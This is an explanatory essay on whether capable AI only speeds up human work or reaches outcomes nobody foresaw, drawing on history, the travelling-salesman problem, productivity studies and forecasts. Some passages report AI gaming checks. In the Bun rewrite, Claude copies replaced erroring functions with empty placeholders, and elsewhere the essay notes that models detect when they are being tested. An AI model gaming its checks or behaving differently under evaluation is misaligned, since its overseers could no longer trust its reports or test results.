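# Do capable AI systems reach outcomes nobody anticipated, or do human work faster?

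## What it means for an outcome to be unforeseen

Some researchers think capable AI systems only do existing human work faster and more cheaply. Others think a strong search for high scores inherently produces results that nobody foresaw.

### Basic terms

Optimisation means searching a set of options for those that score highest on a stated measure. That measure is called the objective, whether or not it captures what the designers want. The set of options is called the search space, and it contains every option the optimiser could in principle choose.

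*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, uses the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The search space is every sequence of movements that the robot's motors allow, and nearly all of them are useless. The objective is a tally of points, which rises as the mug gets closer to the sink and falls if the mug breaks. The robot trains by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. It starts with more or less random movements. Whenever a movement earns points, the training procedure adjusts the control program to make similar movements more common, without an engineer ever writing down the path of the arm.

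A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. For the mug, a camera that confirms an intact mug is in the sink would be enough. The check uses no information about how the mug got there, so a strange solution will pass as readily as an ordinary one.

Designers often have to settle for a proxy, an objective that only partly matches what people want. If a household robot's owner wants a tidy house and its designer rewards it for reducing visible clutter, the robot may learn to push things under the table. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend.

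Digital evolution is a form of optimisation that doesn't require a learning robot. A program copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the ones that score best on a "fitness function", such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls. The fitness function is an objective in the sense used here. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of surprises from the field.

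### Four things that people call unexpected

A solution is unforeseen if the relevant people did not predict how the goal would be reached, even if they predicted that it would be. The best-known case is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Similarly, everyone knew that the poker program Libratus was built to win chips, but professionals did not expect it to bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, where they would usually have bet no more than the pot. Vingean uncertainty, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

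An unforeseen answer is a result whose content contradicts what the relevant experts expected. *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, by Anil Ananthaswamy in Scientific American, describes MELVIN, a program the physicist Mario Krenn wrote to design quantum optics experiments. Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and expected entangled states of at most nine dimensions. One of the program's designs went well beyond nine. Krenn first thought the program had a bug, because he believed such a solution could not exist.

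An unforeseen outcome can be a **side effect**. Suppose the robot carries the mug to the sink by an ordinary path but knocks a vase off the counter on the way. Everyone expected the route and the result, but not the fallen vase, which the objective did not cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists such effects among the reasons a high score may not mean the job was done well. It also cautions that an unexpected strategy can still meet every requirement, and that an unexpected action does not prove that the system has acquired a different objective.

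Sometimes people discover that a system can do a whole kind of task that nobody knew it could. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. Users found a way to make it reason step by step, which its developers hadn't known it could do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) had already described the general pattern: a model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as developers scale it up, but its specific capabilities can't be predicted in the same way.

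Researchers call an ability "emergent" when models perform at chance level up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. Some of that suddenness may come from how answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, in work that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, that sharp jumps appear on all-or-nothing measures while smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. For example, suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A developer who tracked accuracy on single digits would have seen the improvement coming, but would first have had to think of testing addition.

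Better forecasting can reduce the number of unforeseen outcomes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) concerns one small mechanism in language models, the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The experimenters used an earlier sign inside the model to forecast when the mechanism would form in individual training runs. They also built an artificial language designed to make that sign appear for other reasons. In all ten runs on this language in which the mechanism could not form, the sign alone gave a false alarm, while a combination of signs gave none. This is good evidence about one mechanism, but it falls far short of forecasting what a commercial model will be able to do. Meanwhile, testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a dangerous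 capability could go undetected until after release.

### Unforeseen by whom?

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Calling an outcome "unforeseen" is therefore incomplete without saying who failed to foresee it, whether the system's designer, the best experts in the subject, or everybody.

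An outcome can surprise the people who designed an experiment even when others already knew of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Dharna and colleagues recount that researchers had watched ordinary learning agents play this game repeatedly, and the agents kept betraying each other. The researchers then trained agents that took account of how their own moves would change what the opponent learned. To the researchers' surprise, these agents settled on tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and betraying only a player who has betrayed you. Game theorists had known that strategy since at least 1981.

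A follow-up system reported in 2022 arrived at a family of "extortion" strategies that theorists had described only about a decade before. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the experiment had come first, a machine would have been credited with the discovery. The system itself would have been the same. The order of publication hardly matters to whether people could have found these strategies, because theorists did find them on their own.

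AI systems surprise experts less often than they surprise their own designers, and even then the experts may have seen the surprising move before. Poker professionals had seen enormous bets before Libratus made them. Weak players often made them for no good reason, so strong players had dismissed the idea. The professionals had not foreseen that such bets are profitable when a player makes them in the right spots with the right mix of hands.

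The claim that nobody foresaw an outcome is the most impressive kind and the hardest to support, because it requires knowing what everybody has thought. MELVIN's puzzling design turned out to generalise a technique that physicists had worked out in 1991 and 1994, which uses overlapping photon paths. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who had no part in the project, told Scientific American that nobody had thought of the generalisation in the decades between, a claim he necessarily limited to his own knowledge.

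Outsiders can find it hard to establish what even a system's designers expected. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the skill probably came from explicit reinforcement learning, more than from a research breakthrough or larger-scale training on text. If so, the developers were aiming for the skill and were not surprised by it. News of an ability is also weak evidence that nobody foresaw it. Laboratory tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, found evidence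 that proteins designed by general-purpose models bind to five targets. Many readers may not have expected that result, but someone at OpenAI thought it likely enough to fund the tests.

Whose expectations matter depends on why we ask whether an outcome was unforeseen. A historian of ideas wants to know whether anyone had thought of it before. An engineer writing a safeguard only needs to know whether they anticipated it themselves, because a trick they have never heard of will get past the safeguard even if it was published forty years ago.

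Hindsight bias and the level of detail in a description distort all of these judgements. People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this before they dismiss an experimenter's surprise. Level of detail matters because people can foresee that the trained robot will put the mug in the sink without foreseeing the angle of its elbow two seconds in. Every outcome is unforeseen if it is described in enough detail, so anyone who claims surprise has to describe the outcome at a level of detail that somebody could have predicted.

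### Purpose and effect

"AI is for doing our work faster" and "AI does what we would have done, only faster" sound alike, but a person can accept one and reject the other. The first is a claim about AI's purpose, and the second is a claim about its effect. The second means that AI provides a speed-up, which is a result reached sooner or more cheaply that people would have reached anyway by similar means.

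MELVIN began as a way to save labour. In late 2013 Krenn and his colleagues spent weeks at blackboards trying and failing to find an arrangement that would entangle three photons in a particular way. To speed things up, Krenn wrote a program that calculated what a given arrangement would produce, then extended it to combine lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other parts at random and test the results. Within hours it found a solution that three experimentalists and a theorist had not found in months. That was the faster work Krenn had wanted, but the same program later produced the design with the two crystals, which Steinberg said people "might never have done".

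Steinberg also calls these programs "just amazing tools". This is consistent with his other views, since he accepts the modest claim about purpose but rejects the modest claim about effect. Eric Cavalcanti, another physicist, is more reserved about the effect and thinks that such algorithms are still far from having truly new ideas. Conversely, someone could believe that AI ought to be for discovery but has so far mostly saved time. A builder's intentions are poor evidence of the effect either way, because they do not change which options are in the search space or which of them score well.

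### The shortest tour of 20 cities

Speed and surprise can also come in the same result. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities and return home by the shortest route. From the home city there are 19 choices for the next stop, then 18, then 17, which makes 19! orders in all. Every tour has the same length as its reverse, so the number of different tours is

19!/2 = 60,822,550,204,416,000, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

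A person who measured one tour a minute would need more than 100 billion years to measure every tour of 20 cities. A computer that measured a billion a second would finish in a little under two years. A faster method, which mathematicians found in 1962, takes a number of steps proportional to n²2ⁿ for n cities. It finds the shortest route through each small group of cities for each possible last city, then uses those routes to find the shortest ones through larger groups. For 20 cities, n²2ⁿ is about 420 million, less than a second's work at a billion steps a second.

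Nobody can name the best tour before somebody has searched for it, so it is an unforeseen solution by the definition above. It is not an unforeseen answer, because no expert had expected a different tour to be the best. Finding it takes no new idea, only a lot of adding and comparing. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known theorem that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them, and the tour shows that this kind of unpredictability can be quite ordinary.

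People can sometimes find the best option even in a very large search space. *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a 1962 contest in which Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest tour of 33 places. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁵ such tours, and a machine that listed a thousand trillion of them every second would need some four trillion years. Several contestants still submitted the shortest tour, though none of them could be certain that it was. The difficulty of verification depends on the question. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a tour is shorter than some target, but checking that no shorter tour exists requires a proof. Three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation had produced such a proof for 49 American cities in 1954, by hand and in a few weeks.

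Experiments support this. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) gave 28 people 28 maps of this sort, told them the length of each tour they drew, and let them try as often as they liked. On one map, a participant reached the shortest tour in 16 attempts. A standard search program that makes random changes needed 1,600 steps on the same map in the best of its 1,000 runs. People tended to keep the stretches that belonged to the best tour and redraw the rest, so they didn't have to look at most of the options.

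### Reachable and foreseen

A result is human-reachable if skilled people could have found it within a stated amount of time and effort. The limit is needed because enough people with enough time could find almost anything. In the table below, the limit is ten skilled people working for one year with pencil and paper.

| | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-reachable** | Copying a handwritten ledger into a spreadsheet | Finding the shortest tour of 20 cities |
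| **Not human-reachable** | Confirming, case by case, that a rule which mathematicians believe holds for the first trillion whole numbers | Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a microchip |

The ledger is the clearest example of a speed-up. The 20-city tour is also a speed-up, although nobody could have named the result in advance. Nobody could work through the trillion cases by hand, but the result would surprise no one. The solution to the microchip problem was both unforeseen and out of reach by hand, yet mathematicians found it by computer in 2006 using methods developed from the RAND team's work of 1954. Even a result of this kind may therefore rest on ideas that people supplied.

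An outcome's classification also depends on what the ten people are allowed to use. With a computer, they could reach the microchip tour, so people who see AI as a faster worker and people who see it as a source of the unforeseen can classify the same result differently. This also makes MELVIN's two-crystal design hard to classify. It was clearly unforeseen, because Krenn suspected a bug, but we can only guess whether physicists would have reached it with more years of work by hand. Steinberg's "might" leaves that question open.

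## The case that AI mainly does human work faster

People who say AI mainly does human work faster can mean different things. Some mean that a machine can only work out what people have put into it. Others mean that AI's value lies in the hours it saves on tasks people already do. Still others expect it to bring forward discoveries that scientists would otherwise have made decades later. Someone can accept any of these claims without the others, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the rest.

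### A machine that originates nothing

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and so help them use what they already knew. She wanted to correct exaggerated hopes, but she also warned that people who give up such hopes often then undervalue the invention.

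Lovelace's remark concerned the engine's methods more than its results. Elsewhere in the notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's orbit, where astronomers had published competing values for about 295 of the numbers that describe its disturbances. The values agreed exactly in only 101 cases, and in 14 they differed even in sign. She thought such disagreements usually came from slips in calculation, which the engine would not make.

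She also imagined running the engine on formulas people had made up arbitrarily, which might produce numbers nobody would otherwise have thought to look for. She expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". Krenn's program MELVIN later found useful designs among arbitrary combinations because, unlike the engine, it could test each one.

In 1950, Alan Turing answered a variant of Lovelace's remark, the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him often, usually because he hadn't calculated enough or had hastily assumed that two voltages were equal and then forgotten he had assumed it. These surprises are weak evidence of anything new in the machine, since a more careful engineer would have avoided them.

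Turing's better point was that the objection rests on a mistaken assumption, that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. If that were true, there would be no value in working out what follows from data and general principles, which is most of what mathematicians do. Elsewhere in the argument, he described a small program of his on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the response to a number they had not yet tried. The challenge was for an observer who saw only the replies, since the program's author could always predict the next one by following the same steps by hand.

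Turing expected learning machines to be harder for their makers to follow. Someone who uses a computer for an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine, he thought, would often know very little about what was going on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

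Ten years later the argument had a working example in programs that played checkers. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, cited them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) when he asked readers to reject entirely the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them.

The simplest such program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as mobility and pieces won or lost, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops occasionally to review past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. People chose the factors whose weights the program adjusted. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them, and that their tactics could be "quite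 unforeseen".

Wiener based his claim that these programs played originally on the word of people who had played against them. He described no games or positions, so a reader can't tell whether a strong player would have found the tactics unfamiliar. Beating the programmer is also a modest standard, because the programmer may not be good at checkers.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. He named his opponent in the reply, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The passages in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contain an argument of three premises and a conclusion:

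1. A machine has no will and does not work by magic.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, specified in advance, or else subsidiary intentions that follow from those by rules the programmer specified.
3. A machine cannot do any of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Therefore "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction.

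Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic, or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

The conclusion depends on whether "put in" means that people supplied everything that determines the output or that they knew the output beforehand. Samuel's premises support only the first meaning, but Wiener was writing about the second. Even the premise about subsidiary intentions leaves room for surprise, because the programmer writes the rules for deriving those intentions but the machine derives them.

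A short calculation shows how much the two meanings can differ. It starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. A programmer can write this in a few lines, and the rule determines every step. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in 10 steps and never rises above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Few people would guess this difference from reading the rule, and the programmer, like anyone else, has to work through the steps or let the machine do it.

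A program can also surprise its makers with a better method. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a report for Fortune magazine, described the Logic Theory Program, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw introduced in 1956. The program found its own proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. At least one proof was shorter and more elegant than theirs. Newell, Simon and Shaw had programmed a way to search for proofs but had not supplied that proof.

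By 1964 Samuel had a stronger argument. His checkers program now beat him consistently, but he told Burck that it used no information or technique unknown or unknowable to people. He credited its wins to perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected the same to be true of a championship chess program. This argument holds even if the programmer foresaw none of the results, but it assumes that people have years to do the analysis, which they don't during a game.

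Wiener had already conceded something close to this, accepting that people might in principle be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they could build. But he objected that they might understand it only long after the machine had finished the job, which was also why he thought speed alone could do harm. The two men agreed that machines follow their instructions and that people can eventually understand the result, but disagreed about whether eventual understanding gives people enough control.

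Samuel thought people would keep control of machines because instructing a machine takes more understanding than the machine will have. He applied this even to future programs that would change their own rules or design other machines, since somebody would first have to show them how. His own program is a difficult case for this argument, because understanding how to make it learn was enough to produce a player he could not beat. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

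His choice between magic and a mechanical view of people did not trouble everyone either. Newell and Simon told Burck that people are no more or less determinate than computers, because genes and experience program people too. Turing had asked in 1950 how anyone could be certain that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. If "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is also true of people, it is no reason to think machines are less original than people.

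In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see how much good came from computers. He was commenting on a calmer paper from 1952, in which, he noted, Wiener had supposed that computers could not store and process information, which became their main uses. Samuel thought nobody could have foreseen the advances in hardware that proved Wiener wrong.

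### Time saved on existing work

Many people who call AI a faster worker care about saving time or money and have no view about machine originality. Samuel (1962) gave an early statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence*, describing the field as a serious attempt to handle problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines" but still seemed to need human intelligence. On this view, the way to measure AI is to compare the time or money a task people already do takes with and without it.

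Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes one of the largest time savings on record. He used Anthropic's model Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-handling mistakes that Rust's compiler catches before a program can run. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig. With Claude, he did it in 11 days in May 2026, about 33 times faster in calendar time.

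The work was mostly mechanical. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, then set up some 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once. One copy translated a file, two others were given only the resulting code and told to find faults in it, and another applied the corrections. After the translation, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by May 14 the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

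Willison (2026) puts the cost of the rewrite at around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June 17. It starts about 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change, which is a success for a rewrite. The old program specified what the new one had to do and the tests verified the result, so an unforeseen answer had little room to emerge and would have been unwelcome.

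Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he had an interest in the project going well. The year of human work is his own estimate, and no team did the rewrite by hand for comparison. The 11 days and the finished code are easier to trust, since other people can run the program.

Even so, the port doesn't quite fit the definition of a speed-up, which requires that people would have reached the result anyway. Sumner thought a year without bug fixes or new features was out of the question, and he had planned to keep Zig and enforce stricter rules for writing it. People could have done the rewrite themselves but probably never would have. A large enough drop in the work a project takes changes which projects people start, as well as how soon they finish them.

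The project also produced a small surprise. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, the copies of Claude began replacing functions that produced errors with empty placeholders, which removed the errors but also the functions' code. This is reward hacking as defined earlier, and it happened even though the desired result was known in advance, down to the individual test. Sumner stopped it within a few hours by changing the instructions, which included adding a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

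Savings on one project may not carry over to a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone normally reviews before they go in, roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them by the end. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice the load.

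The firm kept up by sending work to automated reviewers instead of human ones, who did not review any faster. The share of pull requests that the firm accepted stayed about the same. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8, while requests to undo an earlier change grew by a factor of 1.4. He and colleagues are cautious about judging quality from these figures. A steady acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality when the reviewers have changed. Nobody assigned AI to changes at random, so developers may have used it for the safer ones. The measures also miss defects that nobody undid, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that the firm produced about twice as many changes per developer, but weak evidence of their value.

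In another study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Simple arithmetic can account for a gap of this size. Suppose coding takes a fraction f of the time needed to produce a release, AI makes it s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then come out faster by a factor of

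1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

An increase of 180% means s = 2.8. If coding were about 36% of the work, the formula would give 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases. At that share, releases would rise by only about 56% even if coding took no time. The 36% is an illustration, because the researchers' figure for coding activity is a maximum and more activity is not the same as faster work. The formula still explains why a manager can see a large saving on one task and a small one on the final product. It also explains why the firm that He and colleagues studied automated its reviews, since review became the next bottleneck once coding was fast.

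### Brynjolfsson's objection

Measuring AI by time saved leaves out anything that people could not do before. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson centres his argument about what engineers should build on this omission. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine replicates something people already do, from augmentation, in which it lets people do something they never could.

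Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job of the time, such as herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and chanting over the sick. Productivity would have soared and the Greeks could have lived at leisure, but they would have had no vaccines, and their health and standard of living would still have been far below ours. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have created since then comes from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. He notes that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that the price of an hour of labour has grown more than tenfold since 1820.

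Brynjolfsson also explains why people keep aiming at imitation. Researchers know a task is possible if humans can do it, and managers can easily compare results before and after they swap a machine into an existing process. The "trap" in his title is mainly that workers whom machines can replace lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains.

A productivity study needs a task with a known human time or output, so it can only measure work that people already do. METR's time horizons, which rate a task by how long it takes a skilled person, have a similar limitation. Even careful studies of this kind could all find speed-ups without showing how often AI reaches results that people would not have reached.

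However, the objection doesn't establish that AI produces surprises. Augmentation lets people do things they couldn't do without tools, but it can be entirely foreseen. A bulldozer moves more earth than any person could with a shovel, and its designers knew that it would. Brynjolfsson mentions machines that use X-rays and machines that etch millions of transistors onto silicon, which do things no human eye or hand can and which engineers planned in detail. His argument is a good reason to reject time saved as the full measure of AI's value, but it leaves open whether anybody can predict what AI will do.

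### Decades of progress in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He imagines AI systems that work as researchers, designing experiments and directing people to carry them out. He argues that a few broad discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that a small number of talented researchers make many of them, so a large number of capable AI systems could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time, data can be scarce and institutions move slowly.

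In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to technology as a whole. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they ask readers to imagine the past hundred years happening in ten. They worry that the people and institutions that make decisions would not speed up to match.

These forecasts imply that AI will follow much the same path as human science, but a person who accepts them can still expect to be surprised most of the time, because compressed progress would be full of things that nobody had predicted. Someone in 1925 who learned that the next century's inventions would arrive by 1935 would have known a great deal about timing and almost nothing about transistors or the internet. People were able to invent both, given a hundred years and a great many scientists, but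 hardly anyone foresaw them.

It is harder to test whether AI would follow the same path, because nobody can observe the next 50 years of biology without AI. Faster research might shift to different problems, or cut short a line of work that human scientists would have pursued for decades. Amodei's forecast uses human progress to measure how much AI could achieve, so it could be correct even if AI made different discoveries.

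The best available measurement of AI speeding up research comes from AI research itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research.

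This is strong evidence that the effect has begun, but doubling is far less than the tenfold increase that Amodei predicts, and AI research is an unusually favourable case. Most of its experiments run on computers, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the basis for the estimate. The rate of improvement also doesn't show whether the models contributed new ideas or just carried out familiar experiments more quickly.

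The formula from the software example implies that research can speed up tenfold only if the parts that cannot go any faster make up at most 10% of the time research takes today. If they make up 20%, even infinitely fast AI could achieve at most a fivefold increase. Much of the disagreement about compressed progress is about this fraction. Amodei accepts that there are bottlenecks but expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that need fewer slow experiments.

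Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the bottlenecks to last much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, which is slow. A laboratory can improve a model in months without changing how a hospital works. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

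The software cases support them only in part. Releases lagged far behind coding, as they would expect, but the rewritten Bun was in daily use inside Claude Code about six weeks after Sumner began. A single company owned both programs and had tests to check the result, so it had to persuade almost nobody. The firm in the study by He and colleagues eased its bottleneck by letting machines do the reviewing, and other organisations could do the same. How long adoption stays slow therefore depends partly on how willing people are to remove the checks that slow it.

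In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that readers had misunderstood their use of "normal" and that it does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument is about how fast AI will change society, and even a slow change can be one that nobody foresaw. Cars spread over several decades, yet few early motorists expected whole towns to be laid out around parking.

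## The case that optimisation reaches results people do not foresee

People who expect strong optimisation to produce surprises start by arguing that a player who is better than you must make some moves you would not have predicted, because otherwise you could play equally well. This doesn't establish much on its own, since the better player might only be choosing more carefully among familiar moves. To reach the stronger conclusion that a capable optimiser will use options nobody had considered, they add claims about how selection works and where people tend to look.

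### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty as a novelist, when he tried to write about characters more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position.
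2. You could then sit down at a board and always play the move you predicted.
3. You would play exactly as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than you, so you cannot predict all its moves.

Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety.

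By this argument, a weaker player cannot predict every move a champion makes, but may still predict most of them. Suppose you can always narrow the champion's next move down to three ordinary candidates but can't tell which is best. Over 40 moves, that leaves 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion. You have almost no chance of foreseeing the whole game, even though no single move would surprise you. Samuel similarly attributed his checkers program's wins to detailed but unimaginative analysis.

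A reader's comment on the Arbital page objects that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly, which would make the machine faster than us but not better. This is correct in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. By the definition used earlier, the move is human-reachable only if the time limit is that long. Even then, the person would have run the program by hand rather than foreseen what it would do.

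### A predictable goal and an unpredictable route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gives an everyday example of Vingean uncertainty in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you are confident that you will reach the airport because you know your friend is heading there and trust them to know the streets. You would make the same prediction if the trip began in another district, even though every turn might be different.

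Yudkowsky is too weak a chess player to distinguish Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only how likely he thinks Kasparov is to win. As an opponent improves, a weaker player becomes more confident of losing, even while becoming less sure of the opponent's moves.

Comments under the essay question whether this has much to do with intelligence. One points out that nobody can say exactly when a thermostat will switch the heating on, but anyone can predict the temperature of the room. Another mentions a pinball, whose path is hard to predict even though it ends in the hole at the bottom. The thermostat is a fair comparison on a very small scale, because it adjusts what it does to the weather. The pinball is a poor comparison because it doesn't adjust. If someone boards up the hole, the ball stops against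 the board, whereas a driver who meets a closed road looks for another.

Unpredictability also doesn't require skill. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that you can't predict an opponent who moves at random, and that each surprising move makes you more confident that you will win. The post itself compares Kasparov with a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a weaker player would assign to Kasparov's moves. Before any single move, the weaker player has the same forecast for both.

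Suppose this forecast always puts a 2% chance on moves that look like blunders. When Kasparov plays such a move, he has usually seen why it works, whereas the machine has usually just blundered. Over 40 moves, the machine has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of playing at least one move that looks like a blunder. Surprising moves are therefore evidence of strong optimisation only if they also lead to good results.

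If people can predict only the goal, they will be surprised by how a system reaches it and by what happens to anything the goal leaves out. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In one of their cases, William Punch helped physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in the hope of finding a new structure like the hollow "buckyball". The search reached very low energies, as expected from its objective, but it did so by putting all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model had failed to rule out. After the physicists corrected the model, the search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

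Confidence that an optimiser will succeed has limits too. No amount of skill lets a gambler beat a fair roulette wheel. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point about stories in which an AI slightly changes one person's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe. It argues that chaotic steps in the chain would make the later ones impossible to predict, however intelligent the planner. Success is easier to predict when the optimiser can observe what happens and correct its course, as a driver does.

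### Why selection leads away from the familiar

A search that picked only ordinary options would seldom surprise anyone, so the case depends on the winner being unusual. The simplest reason to expect this is statistical. Suppose the options' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. If someone draws options at random and keeps the best, its expected score rises with the number drawn.

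| Options drawn | Expected score of the best | Chance that someone who has seen 100 random options has seen one as good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | about 1 in 170 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | about 1 in 17,000 |

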